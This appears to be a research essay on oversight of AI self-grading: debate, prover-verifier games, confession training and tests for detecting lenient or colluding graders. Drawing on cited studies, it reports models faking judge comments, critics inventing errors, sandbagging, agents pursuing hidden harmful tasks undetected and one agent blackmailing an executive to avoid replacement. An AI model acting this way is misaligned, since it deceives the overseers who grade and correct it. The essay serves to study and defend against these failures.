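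Debate can let a judge settle questions that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million and how many of those are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number. If Bob plays well, Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

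The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network that saw only a few pixels of each image, named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. But neither agent could lie about a pixel, whereas an agent debating in words can lie about almost anything.

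Debate discourages collusion because the two players' rewards always add up to the same total. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines one player's expected reward as the probability $r$ that the judge decides in its favour, and the other's as $1-r$. Suppose the critic notices a fault in the patch but keeps quiet, which raises the actor's reward $r$ from 0.3 to 0.9. The critic loses the 0.6 that the actor gains, so it has no reason to keep quiet. If they took turns winning, each would average 0.5, and their combined reward would still be 1, the same as if they competed.

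For two copies of one network, this protection again depends on crediting each copy separately. The total reward is 1 whether or not the critic reports the fault, so a network that maximized only the total would lose nothing by colluding. Training discourages collusion because it reinforces the critic's text when that text lowers $r$.

### When collusion pays again

The argument fails if both sides can gain something outside the debate. Let $\Psi$ be such a benefit and $\lambda$ its weight. The rewards become $r + \lambda\Psi$ and $1 - r + \lambda\Psi$, which add up to

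$$1 + 2\lambda\Psi,$$

so the two sides can now both gain by cooperating. If silence costs the critic 0.1 in the debate but secures an outside benefit worth 0.2 to each side, the critic comes out 0.1 ahead.

Irving and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a debater hacks the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a less dramatic one. Usually several true arguments would win a debate, so a debater can choose among them to serve another aim without causing a wrong verdict. The paper models only one debater with such an aim, but two copies of a network would probably share it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

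A well-meant change to the rewards can also give the agents an incentive to cooperate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. The agents could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

Some later work has nevertheless moved towards cooperation. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that competing debaters misrepresented evidence, sounded overconfident, or repeated each other's arguments almost word for word. It proposes asking both debaters to help inform the judge, and using a program to check their quotations. This may work well for models whose weights stay fixed, but if training rewarded both debaters for appearing helpful to the judge, they would again have an incentive to agree on a convincing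 falsehood.

Debate also fails when both sides make the same mistake, since a critic cannot report a fault it doesn't see. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied groups of copies of the same model that discussed a question after answering it separately. For gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, discussion corrected only 78 of 488 wrong majority answers. On hard maths problems, copies of another model corrected 22 of 80 wrong majorities but abandoned 72 of 1,037 correct ones, so discussion left fewer correct majorities overall. These copies were cooperating, and a critic rewarded for disagreement would search harder for faults, but it would still have the same gaps in its knowledge as the copy it was criticising.

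### Early experiments and a protocol for hidden faults

Researchers first tested whether reading a debate helps a judge. The answer depended largely on what the judge could see, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge when only the debaters could read the text. But when the debaters had no hidden text, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

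Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from showing the judge evidence it lacked. A self-grader can already see the whole patch, so it would gain less. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters against copies of themselves.

Meanwhile, theorists were working on a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the actor defends a broken patch with 20 claims, one of which is false, and makes them so complicated that neither side can tell which one. The critic may be confident that a fault exists but loses because it can't identify the false claim.

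*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) addresses this. The prover divides its case into claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must choose a claim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and debate that claim next. If the prover cannot find an unreasonable probability, the estimator wins.

In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 95 per cent. If the claims are independent and the patch works only if all 20 are true, the patch's chance of working is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. The estimator has made the patch look unlikely to work without finding the fault.

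Some sound arguments also fail. If a working patch depends on 20 delicate claims, small doubts about each are enough to defeat the argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an honest prover can win when its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion. For code, the prover could supply overlapping tests so that its argument does not depend on any one of them. When the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their earlier definition of stability.

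This protocol helps when the network detects signs of a fault but cannot locate it. It is less clear that it would help with a confident mistake. If both copies are wrong about how a library handles dates, the estimator may give the false claim a probability of 99 per cent, unless earlier debates have trained it to give lower probabilities.

### What happens when training rewards the critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for self-grading. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network was trained both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as a frozen judge and voted eight times on each solution. The actor's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was $1-r$. An answer key measured accuracy but was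 not used in the debate rewards.

Without a critic, the actor learned to manipulate the judge by writing comments that posed as the judge's own. At 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

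Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the answer key set the reward. The gain of two points is small. Debate was more useful for keeping accuracy near its peak. Without the critic, accuracy declined as training continued, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also came close to testing instructed collusion. They told the actor to give wrong answers and told the critic to persuade the judge of the wrong verdict, which meant defending the actor whenever it was wrong. At first, critics with this instruction often missed obvious errors or accepted flawed maths. As training continued, the actor began solving the problems despite its instruction, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. The opposing rewards overcame an instruction to cooperate,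 although a habit of cooperating may be harder to train away than an instruction in the prompt.

In that experiment, however, the critic made up arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge believed it. In the main experiment, a standard version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution lowered its reward. Such rewards encourage false accusations unless the judge can recognise them.

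In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long comments and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain subtle faults. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the actor became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticism.

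A critic also has to know something that the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings in which a stronger model wrote and criticised answers and a weaker one judged them. The tasks were programming and visual logic puzzles with known answers. With a critic, the judge's rate of passing wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three pairings, and its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, so developers may not need a full debate.

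In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the debate had no detectable effect. The judge also did less checking once it had the critic's comments, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But if debate helps only when the critic is more skilled than the judge, using the same network for both roles would gain little.

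People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the correct claim 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters had not been trained to win, so the study did not test how well people would cope with a critic that had learned to exploit them.

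### Helpful and deceptive provers

A developer who knows the right answers can instead train the grader on deliberately misleading work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded one network, the prover, for writing solutions that a verifier scored highly, provided the solutions were correct when it was told to be helpful and wrong when it was told to be "sneaky". The verifier was a separate, usually much smaller model, trained with the answer key to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

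In each round of training, a new verifier first learned from solutions by all the earlier provers, including the deceptive ones. The prover then trained against that verifier, and its new solutions became examples for the next verifier. In the terms of the payoff table, the verifier was rewarded for agreeing with the truth. The deceptive prover made that reward harder to earn by supplying persuasive wrong answers, which fixed sets of examples tend to lack.

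Deceptive provers needed more training to fool later verifiers, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, several kinds of attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size did not succeed within 8,000 training steps.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. The prover trained only to get the right answer reached the highest accuracy, but people became slower and worse at judging its work. After training with verifiers, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the prover trained only for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

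The deceptive prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests a risk in keeping both skills in one network. The helpful prover sometimes lost accuracy towards the end of a round, possibly because it shared weights with the deceptive one.

The most important finding for self-grading is that when the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions remained hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. They also suspect that a prover can predict a verifier's mistakes more easily when the two are very similar, the extreme case being identical weights.

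*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This method improved legibility without reducing accuracy, though researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

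### A model that grades its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reward the network for grading its own work accurately. During training, they found that when they asked the network to write a proof and grade it in the same reply, it tended to mark the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found faults.

They therefore trained the model to write a proof followed by an analysis of its faults and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier scored the proof independently, giving $s$, and the model's own score was $s'$. If the reply followed the required format, the reward was

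$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $m$ measures whether the faults listed in the analysis are real and justify the score. With a perfect analysis score, $m = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

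A false claim of success always reduces the model's reward, and the self-grade cannot raise the part of the reward that depends on the proof. Writing a good proof still earns much more reward than writing a bad one and admitting it, so the model has little reason to fail on purpose.

At first, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their scores. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults that justified it. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on those scores to check whether the faults were real. Using the meta-verifier in training raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

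As the proofs became harder, the team relied less on people. The verifier produced many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked any faults they reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses supported that score, and full marks if no analysis found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

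Repeated checking works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a fault, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the verifier can never detect the fault, even a thousand analyses will miss it and the proof will receive full marks. The risk is greater because the models that wrote and checked the proofs developed from the same weights. Training could therefore reinforce a shared error in proofs that the expert labels don't cover.

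The outside evidence for mathematics is encouraging. Experts confirmed that the final model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used the same weights to write and check these proofs. For problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its attempts. A reader can check each step of a proof, whereas an essay may have no single step at which it goes wrong.

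### Rewarding honest reports

A network can also report how it did its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its normal answer and then, on request, writes a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions that applied, judges whether its answer followed them, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also earns the reward for honesty.

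In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the model would have left a higher share of its violations unreported.

OpenAI then trained the model with a weak judge that it could deceive. One task was to write sentences with a set number of words. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence even when the sentence was a different length, and the judge often accepted it. The same judge also scored the reports, yet these became more honest, and by the end they disclosed nearly every violation.

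Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of deceiving the judge with a fake solution. It earns more by cheating. In the report, a lie might again succeed half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest admission with probability $v$ and a lie with probability $h$, honesty earns more whenever

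$$v > h.$$

Admissions are usually easy to verify because the judge knows where to look. A report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer. Critics have argued that this reverses the incentive to admit subtle cheating. If the judge misunderstands 5 per cent of honest admissions but notices only one hidden trick in a thousand, then $v = 0.95$ and $h = 0.999$, so hiding the trick earns more than admitting it. Extra penalties for leaving out serious misconduct could help, but only in the cases the judge discovers.

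The method trains without labels for whether the model broke a rule, so the reward depends entirely on the judge and becomes unreliable where the judge can no longer tell an honest report from a false one. In OpenAI's tests, however, most missed violations occurred because the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty cannot make a network report an error it doesn't know about, so this method does little about errors that the actor and grader share.

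The network also writes its report in the same conversation as its answer, and Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own work too kindly in this kind of setting. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the conversation, because the network can draw on internal information about how it produced the answer. They have not yet measured how much that information improves the reports. The reward for honesty may offset the bias, and a developer could check whether it does by asking for the same assessment in a fresh context.

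In another experiment, in early 2026, researchers trained agents to report misbehaviour as it happened. They instructed agents to pursue a hidden harmful task alongside the user's task, and added a call to a reporting tool wherever the recorded actions served the hidden task. They then trained the agents on about 400 pairs of examples. Across 15 new test environments, the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful task undetected fell from 56 to 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, from 33 to 14 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41 to 9 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

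The experimenters supplied the ground truth, since they had assigned the hidden task and knew which actions served it. The trained agents very rarely reported harmless work. But when the researchers searched for prompts that would defeat the training, neither the agents' reports nor a separate monitor was fully reliable. Using both worked best because they tended to fail in different cases. Developers could not rely on this method to catch ordinary bugs, because it teaches the agent to report bad conduct rather than poor work.

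### Strictness where nobody can check

Most of these rewards depend on an answer key, expert labels or a judge that can recognise a fault, all of which are scarce for work such as essays and research reports. A network might therefore learn to grade maths strictly but remain lenient about everything else.

The tests of self-reporting give the best evidence against this. The researchers trained their agents only on misbehaviour they had requested, but the agents also reported some that nobody had requested. In one scenario, an agent blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it, but also called the reporting tool. Such reports became more common with more training examples. GPT-5 Thinking likewise admitted to kinds of misbehaviour absent from its confession training.

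The training did not transfer equally well to every test. Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after an improved version of the training, and on most tests the admissions were clearer after it. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, the reports appeared to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. The researchers also point out that a model may answer honestly about the rules a report covers and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

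The evidence for the other methods covers a narrower range. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions small verifiers could check were also easier for people to check, but they tested only grade-school maths. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond tasks that a program can check. Kenton and colleagues call the same question the most critical one for debate training, and expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments when there is no objective answer.

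One response is to extend training beyond checkable tasks. Because a confession judge does not need labels, Barak and colleagues propose adding confession training to every task in a model's reinforcement learning. The network would then have no unrewarded tasks on which to learn a different habit. The judge would still be less reliable on some tasks, and training could teach the network to be less candid on them.

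If the network earns a reward for passing its own work on unchecked tasks, training will favour leniency on those tasks, as it does with uneven audits. Separating the grade from the reward removes that pressure, but the grader's strictness would still have to carry over from the checkable tasks to the unchecked ones.

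## Detecting leniency by comparing grades

A grader trained to be strict about maths may still be lenient about its own patches or essays. A developer can test for this by comparing its grades with an outside check, then varying one thing at a time to see whether the grades change. The developer can run these tests without access to the network's internals and without guessing what signal the network might use to collude with itself.

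Most of these comparisons use false-pass rates. The "gap" below is the network's false-pass rate on its own bad work minus its rate on other authors' bad work.

| Test | Keep the same | Change | Number to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer key | The grader and its instructions | Who wrote the bad work | The gap |
| Grader swap | The outputs | The grader, to one from another training run or model family | How much the gap shrinks |
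| Context swap | The output and the grader | Original conversation or fresh context | Difference in false-pass rate on the same items |
| Rewording | The content and the grader | The wording of own and others' work | How much the gap shrinks |
| Planted faults | The fault | Its severity, and whose work contains it | Detection rate at each severity |
| Tracking over training | The tasks and the outside check | The saved versions of actor and grader | Grade inflation at each stage |

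### Hidden answers on the network's own work

For the first test, the developer lets the network write and grade as usual, draws a random sample of the graded work, and only then runs the hidden tests.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs met the requirements behind the hidden tests for 177 programming problems. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by its average rate for the failures of unrelated models. Most judges had a ratio above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was about 20.

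GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks. Its verdicts were 97 per cent correct overall, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate makes the ratio large. A judge that passes 1 per cent of other models' failures and 20 per cent of its own has a ratio of 20. A judge with rates of 40 and 60 per cent has a ratio of only 1.5, although the gap between the two rates is about the same. Developers should therefore report both rates.

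There is also a fairness problem. The bugs that remain in a strong model's programs are probably subtler than a weak model's, so any judge might miss more of them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by matching failures. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a rival, and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced its answer with another model's failed answer to the same question and measured again:

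$$\Delta = s(\text{own failed answer}) - s(\text{another model's failed answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability of choosing the failed answer over the rival's better one.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this subtraction. Most of the rest came from the difficulty of judging hard questions. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B favoured its own failed answers 30.6 per cent of the time, but it favoured other models' failed answers slightly more often. Some of the preference was real, as on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where Qwen2.5-72B chose its own failed answer 62.0 per cent of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than a matched failed answer from another model.

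The matched answers were equally wrong but not necessarily equally convincing. When Roytburg and colleagues used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

### Separating self-bias from quality

Essays and summaries have no hidden tests, so researchers estimate their quality from the judgments of other models or people. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judge's preference for an answer from the model's own preference for it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and counts a preference only if the judge makes the same choice when the answers are shown in reverse order. It then subtracts how often the judge shows equally firm preferences between other models' answers.

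Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, judge $j$ gives an output the score

$$\tilde S = a_j + b_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}],$$

where $S$ is the average human score and each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The term $a_j$ captures general leniency, $b_j$ how closely the judge follows human opinion, $\gamma_j$ self-bias, and $\lambda_j$ bias towards related models. With $a_j = 0$, $b_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

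This method, applied to 5,364 answers from nine models, showed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The biases were small, but so were the differences in quality. The gap between two leading models was 0.02, about the size of the bias.

The method assumes that people and the judge share every bias except self-bias. If the judge scores long answers higher than people do, and its own answers are short, the two effects can cancel so that the estimate shows no self-bias.

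### Swapping the grader

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks with known answers. Among the 21 post-trained models, the stronger problem-solvers marked more wrong answers as correct when the answers came from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer when they came from other families. This is consistent with self-favouring, but also with shared error, since the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be ones it cannot recognise.

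A substitute grader from another training run of the same starting model shares the network's inherited habits but should not know a convention that arose in this run. A substitute from another model family has neither. If the gap vanishes with the first substitute, it probably arose during training, as a code would. If it vanishes only with the second, it more likely comes from the shared starting weights, as a familiar style would. A gap that persists with the first substitute could still come from a code, because very similar runs can arrive at the same convention, as some Hanabi agents did.

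A substitute grader that rejects almost everything will also eliminate the gap, so the developer should check that the substitute passes other authors' bad work at roughly the same rate as the original grader does.

Unrelated graders can also share errors, as Zhou's panel did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measures this with the correlation $\rho$ between judges' errors. A panel of $n$ judges is worth about

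$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

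Leading models' errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of small open-weight models. A small model may therefore be a more independent check, but it also makes many more mistakes.

### Changing the context or the wording

In the context swap, the grader scores a patch it has just written twice, once as a follow-up in the original conversation and once in a fresh context. The patch must be the grader's own because the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured often vanished with other models' patches. The original conversation may also contain arguments for the patch, and pasting them into the fresh context shows whether they caused any higher grade in the original conversation.

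The rewording test makes equally light edits to the network's work and other authors' work. For code, the edits can include renaming variables and rewriting comments, followed by rerunning the hidden tests to confirm that the program behaves as before. If the false-pass rate falls only for the network's own work, the grader was responding to wording. Either a familiar style or a signal to pass the work would produce this result. A signal could also survive a light edit, so an unchanged gap in false-pass rates does not rule one out.

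### Planting faults and using impossible tasks

A developer can also insert the same fault, of known severity, into working patches by the network and by others, and count how often the grader catches it in each group. The faults might range from a misleading error message to a bug that deletes data. If the grader catches minor faults in others' patches but only serious ones in its own, it is applying a lower standard to itself.

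This test gives little evidence about shared error, because the developer chose the fault. The network might easily spot a planted bug and still miss the bugs it tends to write.

Impossible tasks avoid that problem because the network makes its own mistakes. According to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. If a network approves its own attempt at an impossible task, the grade must be wrong, so the developer needs no answer key. But such tasks can provoke cheating, as they seem to have done in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

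### Following the gap through training

At each saved stage of training, the current actor attempts the same set of tasks, the current grader scores the results, and an outside check that never affects the reward measures their true quality. If the scores increasingly exceed the measured quality, the grades are becoming less accurate, but either the actor or the grader could be responsible.

Saved copies can separate the two. Let $f_{ag}$ be the false-pass rate for actor $a$ and grader $g$, with 0 for the version before training and 1 for the version after. In an invented case, the old grader passes 30 per cent of the old actor's bad work and 45 per cent of the new actor's, so the actor has become more persuasive. The new grader passes 35 per cent of the old actor's bad work, so it has become slightly more lenient. Together, these changes would lead one to expect about 50 per cent for the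 new pair. If the measured rate is 75 per cent, the excess is

$$(f_{11} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{00}) = (75 - 35) - (45 - 30) = 25 \text{ points}.$$

Zhou made part of this comparison by regrading answers with the starting model. The excess term is the most useful of these numbers for finding a code, because it measures how far the two roles have adapted to each other. However, training might also have caused the excess by teaching both roles the same new mistake. Pairing the new actor with a grader from another run helps only if that run did not teach the same mistake.

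### Which results point to which route

| Result | Most likely route | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work passes at a similar rate whoever wrote it | Plain grade inflation | The grader lacks the skill to find the faults |
| The gap vanishes in a fresh context | Self-attribution bias | Arguments in the conversation, or mutual approval between agents that remember earlier reviews |
| The gap vanishes with an unrelated grader and was present before training | Self-preference | A substitute that rejects nearly everything |
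| The gap vanishes with an unrelated grader and arose during training | Learned self-favouring or a passing signal | A new mistake that training taught both roles |
| The gap survives with an unrelated grader | Shared error | Faults that are hard for any grader to see |

Several routes can operate at once. In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 400 broken patches written by a coding agent and 400 written by other models for the same bugs.

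| Grader and setting | Agent's broken patches passed | Others' broken patches passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own grader, original conversation | 50% | Not applicable |
| Own grader, fresh context | 38% | 18% |
| Own grader, fresh context, reworded patches | 30% | 18% |
| Copy of the grader from before training, fresh context | 37% | 18% |
| Unrelated grader, fresh context | 24% | 16% |

Moving to a fresh context removes 12 points, which suggests self-attribution bias, and leaves a gap of 20. The unrelated grader has a gap of 8 points, so that much probably comes from shared errors or from faults that are hard to see. The other 12 points are specific to the agent's own grader, and rewording removes 8 of them. The copy from before training is almost as lenient towards the agent's patches, so the preference for their wording seems to come from an existing bias towards a familiar style rather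 than a code learned in training.

That leaves 4 points unexplained. With 400 patches in each group, the margin of error on that figure is about 8 points either way, so it may be due to chance.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a grader passes 55 per cent of one group of bad outputs and 50 per cent of another. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Under the normal approximation, the true difference $d$ must then be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. With $n$ items in each group and rates near one half, the standard error is about $\sqrt{1/(2n)}$, so

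$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2}{2d^2} = \frac{3.92}{d^2}.$$

For $d = 0.05$ this gives about 1,570 items per group, and for rates of 50 and 70 per cent about 100. Only bad outputs count towards these totals, so if a fifth of the agent's patches are broken, finding 1,570 broken ones means checking about 7,850 patches.

Testing whether a gap shrinks with another grader means comparing two differences. With four separate groups, detecting a 5-point change takes about 3,140 items in each group. Grading the same items in both conditions takes far fewer, because only the verdicts that change add information. If a context swap changes the verdict on 10 per cent of items, with a net shift of 5 points, about 310 items are enough.

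Collecting more votes on each item does not make up for having too few items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* drew repeated samples of 100 items, each with votes from ten judges. On one type of question, treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a significant result in 28 per cent of samples where a test that counted items did not. The same problem may affect Pombal and colleagues' margins of error. They resampled individual verdicts, but the 5,685 hidden tests came from 177 problems, and verdicts on the same program are likely to be wrong together.

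If a rare behaviour appears in one of every 1,000 approved patches, the chance that $n$ random audits include at least one case is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 audits. An auditor who recognises only half of the cases needs about 6,000 audits for the same chance of catching one.

Few teams can read that many transcripts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and uses several AI reviewers to search its test records. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. These reviewers are graders too, so a developer has to measure how much cheating they miss.

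### When the model recognises the test or nobody knows the truth

A grader may be stricter when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79 per cent accuracy, up from 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. Random audits of live work largely avoid this problem if the developer chooses the items after the network has graded them, because nothing marks them as a test. Planted faults and impossible tasks are easier to recognise as tests.

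The shortage of known correct answers is harder to get around, because even trained people may disagree without an answer key. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, all three human raters gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

One remedy is to label a small sample by hand and use it to correct the remaining grades. If the grader passes a share $t$ of good work and $f$ of bad work, and its overall pass rate is $\hat p$, the corrected accuracy is

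$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - f}{t - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also gives a variance formula for the corrected accuracy, from which its margin of error follows. With $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and a pass rate of 50 per cent, the corrected accuracy is 33 per cent. With 100 labelled good answers and 100 labelled bad ones, the 95 per cent interval is about 21 points wide, even if the grader scores a very large number of answers. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 880 labels in total, split equally between good and bad answers.

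The labelled examples must also be the network's own work. Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid on new kinds of work only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether the work is correct. Self-preference breaks that condition. Suppose a grader passes 90 per cent of all good work, 10 per cent of others' bad work and 40 per cent of its own bad work. If half of its own work is good, it passes 65 per cent of that work. Correcting this figure with the error rate from others' work gives $(0.65 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 69$ per cent, which is further from the true 50 per cent than the uncorrected figure.

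*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this in a comparison of two models on biology questions. The judges were much better at separating right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed the judges had the same error rates on both models put the wrong one ahead, with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $t - f$ separately for each model and distrusting the correction when the estimates differ or are close to zero. For a self-grader in training, this means labelling recent outputs from the network itself and repeating the estimate as the actor and grader change.

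## Looking for the signal in the text and inside the network

Comparing grades can show that a grader grades its own network's work more leniently, but it doesn't identify the feature the grader responds to. A developer who suspects a signal can look for it directly in the text the actor writes or in the network's internal activity.

### What a test on text alone can find

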